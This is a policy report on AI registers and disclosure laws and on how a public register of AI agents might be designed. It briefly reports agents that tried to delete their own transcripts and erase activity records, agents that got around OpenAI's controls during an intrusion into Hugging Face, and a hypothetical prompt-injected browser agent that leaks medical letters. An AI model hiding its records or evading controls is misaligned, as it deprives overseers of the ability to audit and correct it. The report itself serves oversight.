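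Even with this access, the investigators could examine only the dates that OpenAI set, and both the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope. The developer's logs can also be incomplete or wrong. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter or delete their own transcripts, and Asymmetric Security reported signs that agents had tried to erase records of what they did. An investigator who can compare the developer's logs with the affected website's logs is more likely to notice what is missing from either.

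## Which laws require AI systems to be registered or documented, and do they reach agents?

The five main official AI registers cover risky uses, tools used by public bodies, or services offered to the public, and an agent appears in them only if it fits one of these categories. California and the EU require developers of the largest models to publish or report safety information, but these duties mostly concern the model, not the products built on it.

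### Five official registers

| Register | Who registers | What the public can see | Size at a dated count | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database for high-risk systems | Suppliers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring; public bodies that use it | Most entries, but not those on policing and migration | No entries, because the database isn't open | AI Act, Articles 49 and 71 |
| US federal inventories | Federal agencies, except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Every use that agencies may lawfully release | 3,611 uses for 2025 | Federal statute and White House instructions |
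| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other public bodies | A plain summary and a technical description | 33 records in January 2025 | Government policy, not statute |
| China's algorithm and generative AI filings | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Service, provider and filing number | 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 | Binding regulations |
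| Dutch Algorithm Register | Government bodies | The published entries | About 5% of 433 central government AI systems in a 2024 audit | Government commitment, without a general legal duty |

The numbers of American and Chinese entries can't be compared directly, because each American entry is a use of AI and each Chinese entry is a service. A single product could account for dozens of American entries but only one Chinese entry.

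### Europe's duty to register in a database that isn't open

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats certain uses as high-risk and lists many of them in its Annex III. They include hiring, school admissions, public benefits and policing. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 49*, three groups have to register:

- A company that supplies a high-risk system for a listed use must register itself and the system before putting it on the market.
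- A company that supplies a system for a listed use, but concludes that it poses no significant risk, must register it too.
- A public authority must register its own use of a high-risk system. Private companies that use one may do so voluntarily.

Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

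In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to register, Article 49, is in the fifth. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore records that duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026.

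The Commission won't open its database of high-risk AI systems until the second half of 2027, according to Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*. Until then, a company can hardly be at fault for failing to register. It could also argue that it has no high-risk system to register yet, because the rules for classifying systems are in one of the postponed sections. The duty to register probably won't have much effect before late 2027.

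A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

#### What an entry will contain

*Annex II* from Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reproduces the original list of fields. A supplier of a high-risk system provides 13 items, one of them optional. They include the system's name and purpose, a concise description of its inputs and "operating logic", the countries where it is available, and whether the supplier has withdrawn it. No field specifically covers the underlying model, the tools an agent can use, its level of autonomy or past incidents.

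Readers could learn more from two documents that the supplier must upload with the entry: the instructions for use and a declaration that the system complies with the law. Under the AI Act, the instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight. For an agent, they could be more informative than the rest of the entry.

Suppliers that exempt their own systems from the high-risk category have less to disclose. The Commission first proposed to drop their registration altogether, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The final law kept the requirement but deleted two of the nine fields, which covered the countries involved and a short summary of why the system is not high-risk. Readers will still learn which legal exemption a company relies on, but not its reasons. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

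Article 49 still requires suppliers in policing and migration to fill in field 9, which no longer exists after the deletion.

### The American inventories and their gaps

US federal agencies list their uses of AI rather than the products themselves. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told them to include planned, trial, active and recently retired uses, whether they built or bought the system. They had to send their inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. Agencies may withhold information that the law protects, but avoiding embarrassment is not an acceptable reason.

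There are 23 general fields, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, the vendor and whether it involves personal data. Nine more cover risk management, such as testing before use, independent review, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. Agencies have to fill in those nine only for fully deployed uses that they class as "high-impact".

Agencies can report 20 common uses of AI collectively, without a full entry for each. These include generating code, managing security controls and booking travel accommodation. A coding agent that can run commands on a government computer could therefore appear only as a line about generating code, unless the agency decides that its use is high-impact.

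#### How much did use grow?

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that federal AI use cases rose 105% from 2024 to 2025, from 1,757 to 3,611. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the rise at nearly 70%. The two articles start from different totals for 2024. The smaller increase is the better figure because OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had reached 2,133 use cases by 23 January 2025.

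Even that increase overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research and development uses and had not changed its strategy much.

#### Missing and changing entries

In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 15 of the 20 of these inventories it examined had incomplete or inaccurate data.

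The 2025 edition still has gaps. FedScoop reports that some agencies don't maintain the required identification numbers, which makes it hard to follow a use from year to year. Agencies also left the subject category blank for a significant share of uses. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, found that the Department of Veterans Affairs gave less detail on safeguards than in the previous edition.

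AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent website, counts 445 high-impact uses, of which only 16 have a recorded appeal process. For each safeguard, it reports that roughly seven in ten agencies have given no information. Some of the blanks are legitimate because agencies don't have to answer for planned and trial uses. Neither figure shows the share of blanks among fully deployed high-impact uses, which would be the fair measure.

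The high-impact label is open to dispute. A use is high-impact only if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, and many relied on this phrase. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, called the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler pointed out that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis.

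Several agencies also changed their entries around April 2026, the deadline for agencies to either apply safeguards to high-impact uses or stop those uses. Some added detail, and others removed the high-impact label. Those removals may have been justified, but the deadline gave agencies an incentive to make them.

### Britain, the Netherlands and China

Under the British standard, departments record tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer section on the tool's data, model, human oversight and risks. This suits agents better than the American form because it covers how the tool fits into a decision. Getting departments to comply has been difficult. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government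 made the standard mandatory.

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out, a rare check on how complete the country's Algorithm Register is. The organisations named 433 systems, of which about 5% (roughly 22) were in the register. Many of the others were experiments or minor office tools that may not have needed an entry. But the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, so they could hardly have known which ones were minor.

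China's system covers private services far more widely. Providers of recommendation algorithms and generative AI must file a self-assessment and details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they serve the public and could influence opinion. The agency publishes only basic facts. By the end of 2024, the agency had listed 302 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 105 applications that used a model already on file.

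That second group is relevant to agents because most of them also run on an existing model. It shows that a government can record a model separately from the products built on it. But the Chinese lists are mainly a tool for controlling what reaches the public, and outsiders learn little from them about what a product can do or how its developer tested it.

### Laws that require disclosure without a register

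California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models don't require developers to register each product. Both apply based on how much computing power was used to train a model, so they cover only a small number of developers.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ computing operations; stricter duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Basic duties for most general-purpose models; safety duties usually above 10²⁵ operations |
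| What developers publish | A report with each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | A summary of training data |
| What they give others | Incident reports and, from large developers, summaries of risks from internal use | Technical documents for authorities on request, and for companies that build on the model |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
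| False statements | Banned if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Fines for misleading answers to the authorities |

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Companies that sign it also agree to write a safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models, and to publish summaries where this helps reduce the risks. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, which will be something like a register of models but won't cover the agents built on them.

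#### What counts as an incident?

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that deletes a company's database would normally not qualify.

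July's intrusion into Hugging Face is harder to classify. Nobody reported an injury, so it would have to qualify as a deception of the developer. The case for this is that the agents got around OpenAI's controls and that the test was about exploiting software flaws, not deceiving OpenAI. But it is debatable whether they deceived the company and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

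The wording of the EU's Code of Practice fits the intrusion better, because it allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But the EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and the model behind most of the intrusion was internal. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is one of the few legal duties that cover the unreleased systems missing from product catalogues, but the summaries are confidential. From 2027, California will publish only anonymised, combined information about the incident reports.

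#### What happens if a developer lies?

SB 53 bars developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risks from their models. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

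The EU can fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. A false claim in a blog post would fall under other laws, such as those on consumer protection. Neither set of rules is aimed at a company that exaggerates how well its browser agent resists prompt injection, unless the claim also concerns the larger risks they cover.

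### Two agents under the same rules

The first test case is a general-purpose browser agent that shops, books travel and fills in forms. The second is an agent that screens benefit applications for a public agency. It reads each form, checks it against official records, asks for missing documents and recommends approval, rejection or a closer look. A caseworker makes the final decision.

| Rule | What the duty attaches to | Browser agent | Screening agent |
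|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | The intended use | Not registered, unless its maker offers it for a listed use | Registered by the supplier and the agency |
| EU duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | The product | Applies | Applies if it writes to applicants |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The model | Cover its model | Cover its model |
| SB 53 | The developer and its model | Covers its model, if large enough | Covers its model, if large enough |
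| US inventories | A federal agency's use | Perhaps a line in a list of common uses | Full entry |
| UK standard | A public body's use | Usually no record | Record required in central government |
| Dutch register | A public body's use | Usually no entry | Entry expected |
| China's filings | A service for the public | Probably filed, if available there | Probably not, if only staff use it |

#### The browser agent

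High-risk status in the EU depends largely on a system's intended purpose, a general principle in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The browser agent can do many risky things, but its maker doesn't sell it for any one of them in particular. If an employer uses the agent to reject job applicants, the employer can become responsible as if it had supplied a high-risk system, and the agent's maker may never learn of that use.

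Who supervises the product depends on who made the model. The European Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over most systems whose supplier also developed the model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. It would therefore supervise an OpenAI browser agent that runs on OpenAI's model. A national authority would normally supervise an agent like Perplexity's Comet when the agent runs on another company's model. Two products that do the same job could have different supervisors, and neither would have an entry in the database.

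Suppose the agent follows a hidden instruction on a web page and emails its user's medical letters to a stranger. SB 53 would not require a report, because nobody has been injured and the event is far from a catastrophe. The EU's incident rules for high-risk systems would not apply either, and for listed uses they don't begin until 2 December 2027, according to Latvia's central bank. The model's developer might have to report the event if it amounted to a serious breach of fundamental rights. A company responsible for the data might have to tell a data protection authority within 72 hours. Neither report would create a public record of the agent's failure.

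The public is more likely to learn something if the AI Office takes action, because it must publish any decision that a company has broken the rules, with the company's name and any penalty. These decisions could be useful evidence for a catalogue, but they would arrive long after customers had started using the product.

#### The screening agent

The registers work much better for the screening agent, because deciding who gets a public benefit is a listed use in the EU. Once the database and the main rules are in effect, the supplier will file its 13 items. The agency will add an entry summarizing its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and, where required, its data protection assessment. An agency that builds the agent itself may have to file both.

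The caseworker's role makes a large difference in the United States but apparently none in Europe. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An American agency could argue that the caseworker's judgement, rather than the agent's recommendation, is the principal basis for each decision. If that argument succeeds, the use stays in the inventory, but the agency doesn't have to answer the nine questions about testing, appeals and other safeguards. A caseworker who approves 200 recommendations a day may not be exercising much judgement, and the inventory has no field that would show how much.

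Splitting the work between several agents wouldn't avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that agents that supply data to a decision-making system count as part of that system. An agent that only collects an applicant's tax records would therefore be high-risk if its output influenced the decision. The guidelines were still a draft when Wilson Sonsini described them, so the final wording could differ.

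The agency might instead claim an exemption if the agent only did preparatory work, such as checking that each form was complete. The claim would fail if the agent profiled applicants, for example by using their personal details to predict who was likely to commit fraud. If the exemption held, the supplier would still register the system, in the shorter form without reasons.

If the same agent screened asylum claims instead, its entry would go into the non-public section, which has about half as many fields. The US federal inventory would not cover a state or city agency, even if it used the same software as a federal one.

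A complete entry can go out of date when an agent's settings change. Suppose the agency lets the agent reject incomplete applications without a caseworker. The American form has no field for the agent's permissions, so the description of its purpose and outputs could stay the same. The supplier and the agency have to update their parts of the European entry if the change affects the information there, but the supplier may not know about the new setting, and the agency's fields are mainly for summaries of its assessments. Both entries could therefore still look correct after applicants lose the human check on their applications.

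## What would a public register of agents need?

A public register would need a rule for what counts as one agent, a threshold for entry, a responsible party for each entry and a way to keep entries current. In their paper on the first edition of the AI Agent Index, Casper and colleagues suggested that a regulator or standards body could maintain a similar index and connect it to a register of models, but they left the details open. Later proposals address parts of the design, though most concern models or individual running agents rather than products.

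### What counts as one agent?

Suppose a platform has 20,000 business customers. Each has built three agents, and each agent handles 200 cases a day. The platform releases a new version every month.

| Unit | What one entry describes | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The platform | 1 |
| Version | The platform as released in one month | 12 a year |
| Configuration | One customer's agent, such as the furniture shop's complaints agent | 60,000 |
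| Running instance | That agent handling one complaint | 12 million a day |

The AI Agent Index counts products. The 2024 edition put all versions and configurations of a system under one entry. In the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues also combined a company's ready-made agents with its agent builder if both served similar purposes. This keeps the work manageable, but such an entry can't show, for example, that one shop lets its agent issue refunds without approval.

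Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, go to the other extreme and propose an ID for every instance, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one of them. Each ID would have a part for the system and a part for the instance, and would link to information such as a system card and past incidents. The paper suggests rules for awkward cases:

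- A saved session keeps its ID when the user reopens it, because its history still affects its behaviour.
- A fine-tuned system (one that someone has trained further) gets a new system ID, with a link to the original.
- An agent that starts other agents passes on a link to its own ID.

In one of the paper's examples, a user's agent makes scam phone calls through helper agents at several companies, and police use the links to trace a single call back to the agent that organised the scam. The police might also find the user through internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs could save time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work together, likewise calls for IDs that distinguish otherwise identical copies.

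A register could hold only the system part of each ID, while the company running the agent keeps the instance part in its logs, because nobody could usefully publish 12 million entries a day. For platforms like the invented one, IDs would also need a middle part for the customer's configuration, which contains most of the permissions.

### Which agents should have to register?

The most detailed proposal for a register of models is by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*. A developer would have to register a model before public release if it met any of these conditions:

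- at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data
- at least 10¹² parameters active while it runs
- at least 10²³ operations, if the model specialises in a dangerous area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks

These numbers would work badly for agents. The furniture shop trains nothing, so its agent would never reach them. An agent with a small model and access to a bank account can do more damage than a large model with no tools. The AI Agent Index's tests of prominence, such as whether the developer is worth at least $1 billion, suit a catalogue of influential products but would miss an obscure agent with access to hospital records.

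A threshold based on what the agent may do makes more sense. Chan and colleagues would start with agents that make large payments or contact people. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop of 25 specialists, add opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. This approach would cover many agents that the EU's database will miss. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) estimates that most agents probably fall outside the uses listed in the EU's law. If 5% of the agents on the invented platform could spend more than £500 without approval, the register would need 3,000 entries for that platform instead of 60,000.

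The usual objection to a register is that it would burden small developers. McKernon and colleagues answer that it should ask only for information developers already have, require no particular tests and set fines in proportion to turnover. This is convincing for large models, because few companies can train them, but far more small companies build agents. If a company builds its agent on a platform, the platform could fill in most of the entry from the company's settings and leave the company to confirm it. A small company that builds its agent from scratch would not have that help. Exempting small companies altogether would still be a mistake, since even a two-person firm can run an agent that could empty its customers' accounts.

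Desai (2026) argues that ordinary software engineering already addresses several of the concerns behind calls for new rules. A payment company's server, for instance, can refuse every refund above £100 whatever the agent requests, and no register could prevent a large refund as reliably. But this protects only people who deal with that server. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that someone hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it and could not check it first. That person needs to find out who is responsible.

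### Who is responsible for an entry?

The model's developer, the platform and the customer each control part of an enterprise agent, so each should register its own part. The developer would register the model, the platform would register its product and versions, and the customer would confirm the agent's permissions. Hadfield and colleagues propose a profile with similar information, which would name the agent's provider, its models and evaluations, the person or company it acts for, and whoever approved its permissions.

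Business customers would also help enforce the rules. McKernon and colleagues propose fining companies that use an unregistered model when the law requires registration, much as employers face penalties for hiring people who aren't allowed to work. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that a regulator could use this duty as an off-switch, because customers would have to stop using a dangerous model if the regulator suspended its registration. This would work much less well for a model that people have already downloaded, because no company controls access to the copies.

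#### Companies run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form for agents, the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued, and a public registry would link it to its owners. Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez, make a related proposal in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's Congress is considering a similar bill.

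A business could put its agent in a company with no money, leaving victims with nobody worth suing. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) offers a partial remedy by requiring a surety bond, a financial guarantee that could pay for harm, at the highest of its three levels of registration. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Rajagopalan points out that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations have acted through people whom the law could find, question and replace. An agent's entry in the register should therefore name a person the authorities can reach, whatever legal form the agent takes.

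#### Agents with no accountable operator

Someone who runs an open-source agent at home is its operator and could register it if signing up were easy. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Banks and phone companies could then restrict agents that have no ID. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud companies could help oversee large deployments on rented computers.

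None of these proposals would reach a criminal's agent that runs on private hardware and uses only services that don't check IDs. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents shut out of banks might turn to cryptocurrencies. A register can help honest businesses exclude such agents, but none of the proposals explains how to find the people operating them.

### What should force an update?

McKernon and colleagues would let developers group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's most capable model by 20% in size, computing power or training data, or did much better on a test of dangerous abilities. For smaller changes, the developer would only have to report the new version's name. Developers would also have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

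Read literally, this rule would allow three successive versions to each use 15% more computing power than the last, a total increase of 52%, without any of them needing a full entry. Comparing each version with the last full entry would prevent this.

Size is the wrong trigger for agents anyway. The furniture shop could make its agent much riskier in an afternoon without changing the size of anything. A register of agents should require an update when:

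- the agent gets a different model or a new tool
- the customer removes an approval step or raises a spending limit
- another company takes over the agent
- a serious incident occurs

Many businesses would forget to report such changes. Arbel and colleagues have the best answer, which is to make the agent's transactions depend on its entry. An entry might state that an agent can commit its owner to at most $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. The agent would sign each transaction, and the other party's software would check the signature and the limit against the register. A larger payment would fail, like a card payment over the cardholder's limit. To raise the limit, the business would have to update the entry.

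This would also address a complaint in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the EU's register doesn't link a system's conduct to its record. But it would work only for permissions that an outsider checks. The register still couldn't show that the shop's manager had begun approving refunds without reading them.

Permissions also don't show how an agent behaves. Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures on misuse, successful attacks and reliability. The cards would also cover models used inside the company, including escape attempts and cheating on tasks. That could provide some of the missing information about unreleased models. But the cards would be voluntary at first, and a company with embarrassing figures would have little reason to publish them before others did.

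### What should the public see?

McKernon and colleagues would keep almost everything confidential. The public could look up whether a developer had registered a model, but little else. Hadfield explains that the purpose is to let governments see what companies are building, and that public transparency can be a separate policy. This is reasonable for a regulator's working file, but a buyer comparing two agents would learn almost nothing from it. A register that did the work of a public catalogue could divide its information like this:

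| Who can see it | Information |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Product, version, developer, model, main tools, default approvals, testers and their main results, confirmed incidents |
| A business dealing with the agent | Whether the ID is valid and the agent may carry out this transaction |
| The regulator | Full test reports, weaknesses awaiting repair, the customer responsible for each configuration |
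| Investigators with legal authority | The user's identity and the relevant activity logs |

#### Would it help attackers?

McKernon and colleagues worry that test results could show criminals how to misuse a model. Keeping the details from the public while a developer fixes a weakness largely addresses this concern. But anyone who broke into the register's confidential section would then find the unfixed weaknesses of every registered agent. The regulator could reduce this risk, though not remove it, by leaving the most sensitive reports with developers and inspecting them there.

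#### Would it become a surveillance system?

If agents do people's shopping, banking and correspondence, records of what the agents do also contain details of people's lives. *Visibility into AI Agents* discusses three ways to oversee agents: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring can stop an agent that breaks a clear rule without storing what it did. Logs are more useful for harm that emerges slowly, such as bias in hiring, but they are more intrusive. The paper recommends collecting more detail only where the risk is higher. The companies that run the agents or provide their tools would keep the logs.

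*IDs for AI Systems* compares identifiers to the cookies that websites use to track visitors, and warns that companies could use identifiers to rank people or deny them services. To prevent this, Hadfield and colleagues would give each agent a pseudonym that works like a car's number plate. A shop could confirm that somebody is responsible for the agent, but only the registry could identify that person. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data until a legal process required its release.

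This protects well against shops and advertisers but only weakly against a government that can force the registry to open its files. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that danger but don't solve it. The surest safeguard is not to collect the information, so a register should leave out personal assistants that do nothing risky.

### Who checks the entries?

Existing government registers have many blank and doubtful fields, and a register of agents could easily fill up with unverified text. Fines for false statements would help only if someone detects the falsehoods. Requiring customers to check the register would confirm that an entry exists but not that it is accurate.

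The best defence is to have only a few fields, chosen so that somebody other than the developer can confirm them. Testers could submit their own results, and software could check spending limits at each payment. Inspectors would still have to examine a sample of the rest. Checking 5% of the invented platform's 3,000 entries each year, at two days per entry, would take 300 working days, or fewer than two full-time staff. If the register listed all 60,000 configurations, the same rate would take 6,000 days and about 27 staff, so a register that covers everything is likely to go unchecked.

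The proposals differ on who should run the register. McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to do most of the work so that officials gain expertise. They point to the trouble that followed when American regulators relied on credit-rating companies and let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft. Hadfield and colleagues think independent registries could start without a new law, and Werbach expects legal protections and insurance to attract volunteers. Arbel and colleagues reply that a voluntary system will miss agents that lie about their identity and businesses that would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

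Voluntary registration could work between banks and large companies, which have good reasons to check each other's agents, but it is much less likely to produce a complete public record. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) concludes that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. A regulator with legal powers could require developers to resolve every "None found" by producing a document or confirming that none exists.
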